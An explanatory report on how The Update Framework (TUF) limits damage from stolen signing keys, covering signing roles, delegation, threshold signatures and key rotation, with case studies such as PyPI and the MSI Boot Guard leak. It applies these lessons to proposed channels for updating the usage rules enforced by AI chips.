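# Secure update frameworks (TUF and Uptane) as models for distributing rules to AI chips

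## Why one signing key is not enough

The Update Framework, or TUF, is an open-source design for delivering software updates that limits the damage when an attacker steals a signing key or takes over a server. Uptane adapts it to cars. Both were designed for ordinary devices whose owners want genuine, recent software. Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would have AI chips enforce rules on their own use and let approved parties change those rules after the chips are sold. The changes would arrive as software updates, so whoever controlled the update channel would effectively control the chips.

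A software update system checks for newer versions of software, downloads them and installs them. The Update Framework's *Overview* sorts these systems into three kinds: updaters inside a single application, such as Firefox's; managers for programming libraries, such as Python's pip; and package managers, such as Debian's APT, which manage all the software on an operating system. In each case the client, the part that runs on the user's machine, has to check whether a file from the internet can be trusted.

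### Hashes, signatures and the ordinary update

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, or two different inputs that produce the same hash, for any function it approves. A client that already has the right hash can therefore download the file from any server, hash it and check that the two hashes match.

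It still needs to learn which hash is right, and it relies on a digital signature for that. The signer keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. According to NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry, a valid signature establishes where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot later deny signing it.

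In an ordinary signed update, a developer writes the code, a signer (often the same company) signs it, and a verifier on the user's device checks the signature against a public key already stored there, called the trust anchor. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes this arrangement and explains that the signature proves two things: the code has not changed since it was signed, and a particular party controlled it at that moment. The signature does not prove that the code is safe or that no better version has come out since. Large projects usually sign one small file that lists the hashes of everything else, so a single signature covers thousands of packages.

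### What a thief can do with the key

Suppose a company makes a PDF reader that runs on a million computers. Each copy contains the company's public key and installs any newer version whose signature that key verifies. A thief copies the matching private key, writes a version 4.3 with a back door in it, and signs it.

An attacker who has stolen the signing key still needs a way to answer some clients in the company's place. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) lists several. He can plant false entries in the internet's address directory, divert network routes, or run a mirror, an outside server that carries copies of a project's files. He might also break into the company's own update server, as the attackers behind the NotPetya malware did to a Ukrainian software firm in 2017. Every client he reaches will check the signature and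 accept his files, because he signed them with the company's key.

A week later the company notices the theft. It wants its clients to drop the old key and trust a new one, but they recognise the company's instructions only by the old key's signature, which the thief can also produce. He can instruct clients to trust a key of his own, and any client that does so will then reject the company's real updates as forgeries. Or he can withhold the company's message from the clients whose update requests he answers. The company then has to write to its customers and ask them to reinstall by hand.

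In August 2008, intruders got into the server that Fedora, a popular version of Linux, used to sign its packages. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed it on the same server, where an intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, even though, as Samuel and colleagues point out, the old key may have been compromised.

Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, had a break-in at about the same time. It kept its signing key in custom hardware and believed that the key never left. But the attacker got the signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and Red Hat then had no secure way to make its users' machines reject them. Samuel and colleagues therefore treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key.

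Many vendors rely on a certificate authority, an outside company that vouches for who owns which key. This adds a risk, because anyone who steals or misuses the authority's key can also forge updates. The authority VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. A government can also compel an authority to issue a false certificate.

### Attacks that leave the signature intact

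An attacker can do a good deal of harm without stealing a key. A plain signature does not expire, so a file that a vendor signed in 2019 still passes the check today, even if people have since found flaws in it. An attacker who can answer a client's requests can use genuine old files in several ways.

In a rollback attack, an attacker makes the client accept an older version than the one it has already seen, then exploits a flaw that the newer version had fixed. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps repeating the last answer the client received, so the client stays on its current version and its user never learns of a newer one. In an example from *Attacks on Package Managers* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues), a repository replaces an insecure release of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but a malicious mirror keeps serving the old file list, which is still correctly signed. In a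 mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines genuine files that were never offered together, such as June's mail program and January's encryption library. The Update Framework's *Security* page lists further attacks, including an endless stream of data that fills the client's disk.

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, including the eight most popular on Linux. It assumed an attacker who can answer clients' requests and has kept old files, but has no signing key and knows of no flaw in any current version. All ten were vulnerable to freeze and endless-data attacks. Three signed nothing. YUM and urpmi signed individual packages but left the package descriptions unprotected, so an attacker could falsely declare that a harmless program required a vulnerable one, and the client would install both. APT, YaST and APT-RPM signed the top-level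 list, which contained a timestamp, but never checked whether a new list was older than the last. Only Stork, a research system, made that comparison.

Getting into position to attack was cheap. The researchers invented a company, Lockdown Hosting, and an administrator for it, and rented a server for $200 a month. They applied to run official mirrors for Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora, CentOS and openSUSE, and all five projects accepted. The mirrors' clients included military and government computers.

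From the traffic on their CentOS mirror, Cappos and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of clients a week. The estimate is rough because they had no data on which old packages an attacker could exploit and picked a set at random. Most package managers also refused to downgrade installed programs, so replaying old files worked only on new installations, and the researchers could not tell those from updates in the logs. The flaws exist regardless of how accurate the estimate is. By February 2009 most of the major projects had begun repairs, but *Package Managers Still Vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) found that some of the most popular still did not fully protect their users.

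### From Thandy to TUF

The Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, was meanwhile building an updater. By 2009 a full Tor installation could contain five or more separate programs, and hardly anyone checked their signatures. Even among Mac downloaders, the most careful group, only about 7 percent fetched the signature files. Mathewson (2009) announced an updater called Thandy, which was designed on the assumption that mirrors were hostile and the main repository might be compromised. It blocked rollbacks, detected mirrors that had stopped serving new files, and could cope with a stolen key "relatively gracefully". He mentioned that Justin Cappos had become interested in the work.

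The two efforts joined, and Mathewson and Roger Dingledine of Tor wrote the 2010 paper with Samuel and Cappos. Work on The Update Framework (TUF) had begun in late 2009, according to its specification. Mathewson called TUF a successor or fork of Thandy on the Tor Project developers' mailing list, correcting one of the accounts that describe Thandy as derived from TUF.

Samuel and colleagues also surveyed the update systems of the day, this time asking what would happen if an attacker obtained a key. Their table has sixteen entries, from Linux package managers to Firefox, Adobe AIR and Google's updaters. Every system that signed its files required only one key's signature. Four entries, including Ubuntu's APT, gave the client no assurance that its information was current, and two more gave it only in some configurations. Of the remaining ten, nine got that assurance from SSL, the protection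 behind "https" addresses, and one from Google's own protocol. None used signed files to show that an update was recent. The library managers for programming languages that the researchers examined authenticated nothing.

SSL is a good defense against a malicious mirror, but not against an intruder on the server itself. In the 2008 study, SUSE Linux Enterprise, which ran its own servers and used SSL, escaped every attack described. But the private key for an SSL connection must be kept unencrypted in the memory of a public-facing server, where a single flaw in the web software can expose it. An intruder on that server does not need to extract the key, because they can answer clients from the machine itself. The systems that had dealt with freshness therefore mostly relied on the key that was easiest to steal. The survey is sixteen years old and does not show how these products work now, but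 the same dependence can recur in any new design.

### Compromise resilience

TUF's designers assume that attackers will steal some keys or servers. The Update Framework calls the resulting property compromise resilience, which means that such a theft gives an attacker limited power for a limited time, and the system can recover. In 2010 this property was called survivability.

Preventing break-ins is a separate task, and a formula from Samuel and colleagues makes the difference plain. They define the risk attached to a key as a product:

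risk = (probability that someone compromises the key) × (impact if they do)

Guards, passphrases and special hardware reduce the probability that a key is compromised, while resilience mostly reduces the impact if one is. Red Hat's hardware reduced the probability but not the impact, because a single signature was still enough to authorize a package. TUF instead divides signing among four roles (root, targets, snapshot and timestamp) with separate keys, allows a role to require several signatures, and makes trust expire unless someone renews it. Samuel and colleagues concede that neither probability nor impact can be measured with any confidence, so their formula can guide design but can't be used to calculate risk.

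The protection that The Update Framework (TUF) provides has limits. An attacker who has all the keys can defeat it. If an attacker has even just enough of the root keys, which determine who else may sign, safe recovery is "nearly impossible", according to the TUF specification. Someone who controls a client's connection can always block updates, and TUF guarantees only that the client will notice. The 2010 paper also assumes that the vendor's internal processes are sound. That assumption failed in the SolarWinds attack of 2020, when intruders inserted their code before the company signed it.

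### Rule updates for AI chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for training and running AI models, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that fill data centers. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect the data passing between the accelerator and the outside world. They call the combined device a flexHEG and acknowledge that building it poses hard engineering problems. The guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as a cap on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a signed update could later lower that cap or add a safety test. The power to sign updates might lie with the chip's owner, a group of states, or somewhere in between. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*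 (2025), the second part of the same study, notes that consumer devices typically rely on one private key held by the manufacturer. On a flexHEG, an update could also change how the device accepts later updates, so one forged signature might give an attacker permanent control of the update channel, much as the thief's replacement key did with the PDF reader.

Such a channel would attract both people who want to disable the chips and people who want to remove their restrictions. A hostile state or an extortionist who could sign a rule forbidding all computation would switch off every device that received it. Blocking the channel might be enough if chips stop working after, say, three months without installing an update, as Petrie and colleagues suggest. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent "security blocks" into each accelerator,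 so that the power to disable it is very hard to evade, as a defence against theft and smuggling. An attacker who wants to train whatever he likes may be the chip holder, with physical access to the device. He could forge a permissive rule or leave a strict one uninstalled, which would be a freeze attack carried out by the person who, in ordinary software updates, would be its victim. He could also attack the hardware with voltage glitches, brief disturbances of the power supply that can corrupt a licence check and that, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), commercially available tools can produce.

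## Separate signing roles in TUF

The company with the PDF reader used one key for everything, including naming that key's replacement. Samuel and colleagues started from three things a client needs to know: what an update contains, whether a newer one exists, and which files belong together. TUF assigns each of these to a separate role, and a fourth role, root, specifies which keys are valid for the other three. Each role signs a small metadata file, and the client installs an update only if these files are consistent.

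### The four files

Root's file, root.json, lists the public keys that clients should accept for each role, including root itself, and how many of those keys must sign. Each client comes with a copy. Root signs a new version only when a key changes or the old file nears its expiry date, which can be set years ahead. Because root keys are needed so rarely, people can keep them offline, in a safe or a bank vault, despite the trouble of fetching them.

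The targets role approves the software. Its file, targets.json, lists the name, size and hash of every file that clients may install. The role signs this list, not the programs themselves, each time the company releases software. Its keys should also be offline.

The snapshot role signs snapshot.json, which lists the current version number of every targets file in the repository. The list can range from one file for a small company to thousands for a large repository, and it shows which versions belong together. The role signs whenever any targets file changes. The Update Framework's specification recommends keeping the role's keys offline, although Samuel and colleagues expected some projects to automate the signing, which puts the key on a networked machine.

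The timestamp role signs timestamp.json, a short file that identifies the current snapshot. It signs at regular intervals, perhaps daily, even when nothing has changed. Signing this often with an offline key would be impractical, so the key is kept online, on a server that signs automatically. Because this key is the easiest to steal, the designers gave it very little power. The specification forbids online keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

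Here is a simplified repository for the PDF reader. The letters stand for keys.

```
root.json         version 3      expires 1 January 2029
                  root:       keys A, B, C   (any 2 must sign)
                  targets:    keys D, E      (both must sign)
                  snapshot:   key F
                  timestamp:  key G
                  signatures: A, B

targets.json      version 7      expires 1 April 2027
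                  reader-4.2.exe   48,210,944 bytes   hash 9f3c...
                  signatures: D, E

snapshot.json     version 12     expires 1 December 2026
                  targets.json     version 7          hash 51ab...
                  signature:  F

timestamp.json    version 340    expires tomorrow
                  snapshot.json    version 12         hash c07e...
                  signature:  G
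```

A client that trusts this root file fetches timestamp.json, which leads it to snapshot.json, then to targets.json and finally to the program.

TUF keeps the snapshot and timestamp files separate, although they look alike. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains that clients download the timestamp constantly, so it has to stay tiny, whereas the snapshot grows with the number of targets files. Separating them also lets the snapshot key stay offline. In practice, the snapshot is much larger than the timestamp. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository from which Python programmers download libraries. With over 8,000 libraries, its snapshot file was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed. *Mercury* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and Cappos, 2017) later estimated that on busy public repositories, the existing protections against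 rollback would make each user download metadata two to three times the size of an average package.

### What each stolen key allows

The table below follows the analysis by Samuel and colleagues, who called the snapshot role "release". It assumes the attacker can answer clients' requests and has stolen enough of a role's keys to sign for it.

| Keys stolen | Install malicious software | Freeze attack | Mix-and-match attack |
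|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Targets | No, if snapshot.json lists hashes | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a thief has key G, the timestamp key. The company releases snapshot 13, but he keeps signing new statements that snapshot 12 is current. Clients that receive these statements see today's date and conclude that there is nothing new. He can keep this up until snapshot 12 expires on 1 December, because he can't sign a replacement without key F. If he also has F, he can sign his own snapshots, which makes mix-and-match attacks possible. He still can't add a program that the holders of D and E didn't approve.

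Now suppose the attacker has only D and E, the targets keys. He writes a targets.json that lists his backdoored reader-4.3.exe and signs it correctly with both keys. The client rejects this targets.json because its hash doesn't match the one in snapshot.json. He needs F to change that hash and G to make clients accept the changed snapshot. Samuel and colleagues describe this as several roles sharing one responsibility, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them.

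That protection depends on the hash, which the current specification makes optional. A snapshot must list version numbers, but it may omit hashes to save space if the repository guarantees that each version number identifies exactly one file. A thief with the targets keys can break that guarantee by signing a second "version 7" that lists his own program and serving it to a client that is fetching version 7 for the first time. A client that follows the specification exactly will accept it, because the signatures are valid and the version number matches. In the 2010 design, every snapshot entry carried a hash, so the original analysis could put a plain "no" in that row. The current specification's example snapshot lists targets.json by version number alone. An operator who wants protection against stolen targets keys should include the hashes.

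In practice the timestamp key, and often the snapshot key, will be on a server, and Samuel and colleagues concede that neither may be much of an obstacle to an attacker. Security then depends mostly on the targets keys. Because the roles are separate, an attacker must still both break into a server and get at keys that people keep offline, whereas the thief in the PDF reader example had to do only one of these.

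Anyone who has enough root keys can bypass the separation of roles by signing a root.json that names their own keys for every role.

### Delegation

A small team can approve every release of a PDF reader, but not every release on PyPI, where thousands of independent developers publish their own libraries. TUF therefore lets the targets role delegate signing. Its file names another role, gives that role's keys and states which file paths it may sign for. For example, a delegation for `django/*` would cover everything in the folder of Django, a web framework. The delegate then signs its own targets file in the same format and may delegate further.

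The client enforces the limits. When it looks up a file in `numpy/`, it skips any role whose delegation covers only `django/*`, so it ignores anything the Django developers may have signed there. It must also check the path against every delegation in the chain, not just the last one. That way, even if the Django developers let a colleague sign for `*`, meaning everything, the colleague can still sign only for Django.

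The delegator is not limited in the same way. It can still sign for the files it has delegated, and it can end the delegation by publishing a new file that leaves the delegation out. The delegate therefore has no protection from the delegator, although delegation does protect everyone else from a careless or dishonest delegate.

Delegations can overlap. Suppose the targets role delegates files named `bar` to Bob and all files to Carol, in that order. If both have signed a `bar`, the client uses Bob's because his delegation is listed first. This is a prioritized delegation. If Bob hasn't signed a `bar`, the client accepts Carol's. The repository's administrators may want Carol as a backup, but this may also let someone who steals her key supply a `bar` that clients accept. To prevent that, they can mark Bob's delegation as terminating. The client then searches Bob's files and those of his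 delegates, and stops there even if it finds nothing.

All of this works only if the client software implements it correctly. *tough terminating targets role delegations are not respected*, an advisory listed by Vulners, reports that tough, a software library for TUF, ignored the terminating mark.

### Diplomat

Unlike a company that distributes a PDF reader, PyPI has people registering new projects at all hours and expecting them to be available at once. The key that delegates to new projects therefore has to be online, but an intruder who gets that key can also use it to take control of an existing project such as Django. If the administrators kept the key offline, they would have to fetch it dozens of times a day.

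*Diplomat* (2016), by Kuppusamy, Torres-Arias and colleagues, solves this by ordering the delegations and making some of them terminating. In its "maximum security model", the client first checks claimed projects, whose developers sign with their own offline keys. The administrators sign the list of these projects offline. The client then checks rarely updated projects, whose packages the administrators sign offline. Both delegations are terminating, so the client turns to the role for new projects, which has an online key, only if a name appears in neither place. An intruder with the online key can therefore tamper with new projects but not with established ones. Every few weeks the administrators use the offline key to move the new projects to the claimed list. In the milder "legacy model", an online key signs for developers who don't want to sign for themselves, so their projects remain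 exposed.

The researchers tested these arrangements on PyPI's request logs from 21 March to 19 April 2014. They assumed that an attacker had controlled the repository and every key stored on it for the whole month, undetected. They counted a user as vulnerable if the user had downloaded even one package the attacker could have altered.

When the repository signs everything with online keys, every package is exposed. If the developers of the most popular 1 percent of projects (406 of them) had signed their own packages, 73 percent of users would have been safe. With the top 10 percent signing, the figure rises to 96 percent, and under the maximum model it exceeds 99 percent. Because downloads are concentrated on a few projects, a repository can protect most of its users by persuading a few hundred developers to sign their own packages.

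These figures are calculated from logs and assume that developers protect their keys and that every client checks signatures. Neither practice was common at the time. *Diplomat* found that only 4 percent of PyPI's projects listed a signature and only 0.7 percent of users downloaded one. PyPI has also grown. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, counts more than 900 new projects a day. If the administrators used the offline key once a fortnight, over 12,000 projects would depend on the online key by the end of each interval. The number of users this would put at risk depends on how often people now install brand-new projects, which can't be determined from 2014 logs.

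### Four keys on one server

Suppose a small company sets up TUF, generates a key for each role and keeps all four on its web server so that releases go out quickly. An intruder who copies the folder gets the root key, which puts him in the bottom row of the table, and the company is no better off than with one key. Samuel and colleagues warned that keys a small organization stores together have "the security properties of a single key". The company still has some protection against a hostile mirror that has no keys, because clients check versions and expiry dates.

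It is easy to undermine TUF's separate signing roles by storing all their keys together. Sesterhenn, Gommans and colleagues (2022) spent 18 person-days auditing TUF's specification and Python code for *Source Code Audit on The Update Framework*. They judged the project mature and found four weaknesses, none of which they rated high or critical. The most serious was in the example for beginners, which created a key for every role, wrote them all unencrypted to one folder, and on most Linux systems left them readable by every user of the machine. A comment in the code did mention that root usually has several keys.

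The ability to obtain a signature has to be separate for each role, which usually means that a person reviews the request and can refuse it. Putting the keys on four machines doesn't help if each machine signs whatever the web server sends it. The intruder at Red Hat got packages signed without taking the key.

The table suggests moving the root key off the server first. An intruder could still send out malware, but the company could afterwards sign a new root.json to shut the intruder out. If the company also moves the targets keys, an intruder on the server can only carry out freeze and mix-and-match attacks.

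PyPI's designers faced the same choice. *PEP 458* (Kuppusamy, Diaz and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding TUF to PyPI, and the plan became a "minimum security model" in which online keys sign for the packages. This protects against attacks on PyPI's mirrors and content distribution network but not against a break-in at PyPI itself, as Python's follow-up proposal, PEP 480, acknowledges. PEP 480 would add the developers' own keys and adopt the maximum security model. Cappos (2018), in *TUF, Warehouse, Pip, PyPA, ld-signatures, ed25519*, argued for that model on Python's packaging mailing list, saying that an attacker who takes over the server and every key on it need not be able to reach many users.

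### Can operators manage it?

A common objection to TUF is that few operators can handle so many keys, files and procedures. *Why does it need to be so TUF?* raises this objection in a post for Sigstore, a project that makes signing tools for open-source software. Its author found TUF overwhelming at first. The post favors scattering the root keys, and it advises readers who want to design complicated delegations to ask TUF's maintainers for help. It doesn't recommend the regularly renewed timestamp for most open-source projects, because one missed renewal leaves every user with a warning or a broken updater, but it says the timestamp is probably worth the trouble for critical systems that already have staff on call day and night. A channel for changing the rules on AI chips would be such a system, and it would have far fewer files and signers than PyPI.

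PyPI's record mostly supports the objection. PEP 458 dates from September 2013. In July 2020, after Python had accepted it, a developer with the user name jku (2020) opened a request, *Implement PEP-458*, to add the client's checks to pip, Python's installer. The request was still open in May 2025, with the label "blocked". Two years after the acceptance, the implementers reported in *PEP 458 current status and next steps (feedback requested)* that work was continuing and asked how to make their changes easier to review. In February 2026 the proposal's status was still "Accepted", not "Final", which is how Python marks finished proposals. PEP 480 fared worse, as its sponsors deferred it until someone could pay for the work. According to *PEP 480 status, getting it ready to be reopened for discussion*, money wasn't the only problem, since PEP 458 had also needed long discussions of wording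 and policy.

It was also unclear who would hold the keys. In *Surviving a Compromise of PyPI*, a mailing-list thread about the two proposals, one participant guessed that he, a colleague named Richard, or both would hold the offline keys.

Some people close to PyPI doubted that TUF addressed its main problem. In the *PEP 458* discussion, a member of Python's security response team wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever corrupted PyPI's data in a way TUF would detect, while people uploaded malicious packages every day that TUF would accept as legitimate. Larson's count of more than 2,800 malware reports in about a year supports the second point. The first is a weaker argument, because a repository with no past compromise can still lose its keys, and npm, the equivalent repository for JavaScript, had already been compromised when *Diplomat* was published.

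PyPI instead dropped support in 2023 for PGP, the older system in which developers keep their own long-lived keys. LWN lists PyPI with npm and GitHub among the services that have adopted Sigstore. Sigstore has central authorities vouch for who signed what, so developers don't have to look after keys, but this creates dependence on a handful of providers.

Other projects had finished sooner. By 2016 Docker, whose repository distributes packaged applications, was using Diplomat in production, as were the smaller projects Flynn and LEAP. Some projects found that TUF didn't fit. The developers of OPAM, the package manager for the OCaml language, adapted TUF to their repository and later wrote a separate tool called Conex. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains that TUF's roles don't match the way Guix, another package manager, distributes software through the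 version-control system Git.

So the objection is right that separate roles are hard to add to a large public repository that is already running. PyPI's delays are much weaker evidence of how well an operator would manage the roles once they were in place, because its installer never began checking them.

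## Threshold signatures and replacing keys

Separate roles give no protection against someone who can sign as root. TUF guards against this with a threshold, the minimum number of a role's keys that must sign. Under a k-of-n rule, a thief with k − 1 of the n keys can't sign anything that clients accept. In the PDF reader example, root was 2-of-3 and targets 2-of-2. Samuel and colleagues recommend thresholds for these two roles. They think a single key is enough for the timestamp role and usually for the snapshot role, since a thief gains little from either key.

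### Counting signatures

Every TUF metadata file carries a list of signatures, each labelled with the identifier of the key that made it. The client checks each signature against the public keys it trusts and counts the valid ones. The Update Framework's specification requires it to count each key only once, because otherwise the holder of key A could sign twice and pass for two people. The client also recomputes each identifier, which is a hash of the key, so the holder can't list one key under two identifiers. But the client can't tell whether different people hold the keys, so an employee who has both A and B can meet the 2-of-3 rule alone.

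Cryptographers often use "threshold signature" for a different technique. In threshold cryptography there is one public key, and each holder has a share of the matching private key. Any k holders can use their shares to produce a single ordinary signature, and the client doesn't learn who took part.

Samuel and colleagues trace threshold signatures to 1987 but chose a plain list of signatures for TUF, because the alternatives often need an impractical setup. In some schemes that merge several people's signatures into one, a participant who chooses a key dishonestly can forge the whole group's approval. A list avoids that problem, is easy to program and shows who signed. However, the file grows with every signature. Ed25519, one of the signature types in TUF's specification, uses 64 bytes per signature, so five take 320 bytes.

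### How many keys to require

Suppose five people hold one key each, and a thief has a 5 percent chance of getting any given key, independently of the others. (The 5 percent is only an illustration.) Under a 3-of-5 rule he needs at least three keys. There are ten ways to choose three keys out of five, five ways to choose four and one way to choose all five, so his chance of success is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

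or about 0.12 percent. Under a 5-of-5 rule it is 0.05⁵, about 0.00003 percent, or one in three million.

But people also lose keys, fall ill or refuse to sign. Suppose each key has a 5 percent chance of being unavailable, again independently. The 5-of-5 rule can't be met if any key is missing, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95⁵, about 23 percent. In general, a k-of-n rule can't be met once n − k + 1 keys are missing.

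| Rule | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owners can't |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

The 3-of-5 rule treats the two dangers equally. An operator who fears forgery more than delay might prefer 4-of-5.

Samuel and colleagues say that even 2-of-2 gives small projects some resilience. On the same assumptions, requiring two keys instead of one cuts the chance of forgery from 5 percent to 0.25 percent, but nearly doubles the chance of a blockage, to almost 10 percent. Adding a third key and requiring any two brings both figures to about 0.7 percent. That is a better choice for root, because a blocked root can't sign a replacement for its own lost key.

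Thefts also add up over time. If the 5 percent is a yearly figure and nobody replaces any keys, a thief has a 40 percent chance of holding any given key after ten years, and about a 32 percent chance of holding at least three of the five. If the holders replace all five keys every year, and every client learns of it promptly, the chance that he ever holds three current keys falls to about 1.2 percent over the decade. According to the Sigstore post on TUF, the owners have to add new keys faster than an attacker can compromise them.

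### When several keys fall together

All these figures assume that the thefts are independent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a single event gives the thief all five keys, the risk of forgery rises from 0.12 to 1.1 percent under the 3-of-5 rule and from 0.00003 to 1.0 percent under the 5-of-5 rule. Requiring two more signatures then reduces the risk only slightly.

A flaw in the hardware or software that creates the keys could be such an event. Samuel and colleagues point out that faulty key generation had already affected thousands of keys in use, and that attackers can often work out these private keys quickly. They recommend varying the types of key and the libraries that generate them.

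Keys kept in the same building are exposed to the same burglaries and fires. Holders who work for one company answer to the same management. Holders who live in one country answer to the same courts, and their government may be able to compel three of them to sign.

The signers may also all depend on the same software. Nobody can look at a hash and tell which file it came from, so a signer relies on a program to display the new root file and pass that same file to the device that holds the key. If all five signers use one program and an attacker has altered it, they may each see the correct file while their devices sign a different one. The attacker would then have five valid signatures, even though all five signers are honest and no key has left its device.

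Under a k-of-n rule, no single cause of theft should be able to reach more than k − 1 keys, and no single cause of loss more than n − k. For 3-of-5, both limits are two, so the operator needs to spread the five keys across at least three hardware makers, three buildings, three countries and three signing programs, which few operators will fully manage.

Dividing signing authority among several keyholders doesn't help if the client's own check is faulty. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that Google's researchers forged updates to the microcode, or low-level instructions, inside AMD processors. The researchers found that the processors relied on an example key printed in a NIST publication, which let them create updates that the processors accepted as valid. The forgeries would have worked however many people AMD had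 required to sign.

### Replacing the root keys

Suppose someone steals the laptop that holds key B, one of the PDF reader company's three root keys. The company creates a new key, H, and writes version 4 of root.json, which lists A, C and H and again requires signatures from any two. The Update Framework's specification requires this file to meet both the version 3 threshold, using the old keys, and the version 4 threshold, using the new keys. A and C are on both lists, so their two signatures are enough. If the company replaced all three keys at once, it would need four signatures, two from old keys and two from new ones.

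Requiring the old threshold prevents a thief who has only B from making himself a trusted signer. Meeting the new threshold also shows that enough of the new keys work before any client depends on them, which protects the company from its own mistakes.

A client may have missed several replacements. If it still has version 1, it proceeds as follows:

1. It asks the repository for version 2.
2. It checks that the file is numbered exactly 2 and has enough signatures from the root keys in version 1 and from those in version 2.
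3. It saves version 2 as its trusted root file and asks for version 3. It continues in this way until the repository has no next version.
4. It then checks the expiry date of the last file. If that file has expired, the client stops and reports a possible freeze attack.
5. If the timestamp or snapshot keys have changed, it deletes its saved timestamp and snapshot files. A thief with the old keys might have signed a version number of, say, two billion, which would make every later genuine file look like a rollback.

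The client can't skip versions of the root file, because version 4 may have no keys in common with version 1. The repository must therefore keep every root file it has published. The client ignores the expiry dates of the intermediate files, so a device switched off for years can still catch up.

Under this arrangement, a thief who collects two of version 1's root keys, even long after the company has replaced them, can sign his own version 2 and offer it to a client that still has version 1. The company should therefore destroy its retired keys and ship new copies of its software with a recent root file.

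An attacker who controls the repository can also withhold version 4. Clients then keep trusting every key listed in version 3 until that version expires on 1 January 2029. An earlier expiry date for the root file would shorten this period, but the company would have to fetch its offline keys more often.

### When too many root keys are gone

According to the Sigstore post, losing a key is more likely than leaking one. If the company loses one of its three root keys, the other two can sign a replacement. If it loses two, nobody can sign version 4. Releases can continue until version 3 expires, because the targets, snapshot and timestamp keys still work. After that, clients refuse all updates.

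Before that date, the company may be able to use the ordinary targets keys to sign a new version of the PDF reader with a new root file built in. This works only if the updater is part of the program it updates. In such a program, anyone who can get an update accepted can also replace the root. After that date, customers have to reinstall by hand.

Theft is worse. The company can replace one stolen root key, but a thief with two can sign a valid version 4, as can the company, and a client accepts whichever it receives first. The company is then no better off than if it had relied on a single key and that key had been stolen. When two keys are stolen, The Update Framework's specification calls for new root keys to reach clients outside the update system. It adds that it is safest to assume the attackers have already installed malware.

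### The Boot Guard leak

The owner of a PC can at least wipe it and reinstall the software with a new root file. Some devices have a root key that nobody can replace. Intel Boot Guard checks the first firmware that a computer runs, before the operating system starts. The manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into write-once fuses in the computer's chipset. According to Binarly's *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023), the fuses identify the key that signs a first file, that file contains the hash of a second key, and the second key signs another file, which contains the hash of the firmware. Someone who has the private keys can sign altered firmware, and Boot Guard will accept it.

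In spring 2023 the ransomware group Money Message claimed to have broken into MSI, a Taiwanese hardware maker, and demanded $4 million. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, the group began publishing the stolen data after MSI, the group said, decided not to pay. Matrosov and Pagani count four Boot Guard private keys in the leak, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing ordinary firmware images, affecting 57 products. (The 2023 analysis by their company, Binarly, says the Boot Guard keys affect 166 products, not 116.) Because one break-in exposed more than thirty keys, an attacker who had them could have met a rule requiring several of them to sign.

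MSI could replace the image-signing keys, although Kaspersky's *MSI leak* warns that the problem would take months or years to fade. It says nobody can revoke the Boot Guard keys. Binarly says, slightly more cautiously, that revocation may take years or be impossible by design, depending on the case.

Two years later, Matrosov and Pagani sorted a large collection of firmware by release date and still found leaked Boot Guard keys in files from 2025. Manufacturers have little choice but to keep using a leaked key, because the machines they have already sold accept no other. The researchers had also found a test key, marked "DO NOT TRUST", in use as the master key for Secure Boot, a later check in the startup process. Manufacturers can change that key in a firmware update. After the researchers disclosed the problem in July 2024, the share of affected devices fell sharply, and by May 2025 they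 had found no newly released device with the flaw.

Leaked keys can also affect more than one company. After a 2022 leak of Lenovo firmware, Binarly found one of the exposed Boot Guard keys in devices from both Intel and Supermicro, and suggested that Intel might be generating keys for manufacturers. Intel replied that MSI would have generated its own keys, according to DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft*.

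An attacker with a leaked key must still write the altered firmware to the computer's memory chip. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) describes a similar leak at Clevo, a laptop manufacturer, and says that writing the firmware requires either physical access or a privileged software updater. This requirement gives an ordinary laptop owner some protection, but it would not protect against a chip holder who is the attacker.

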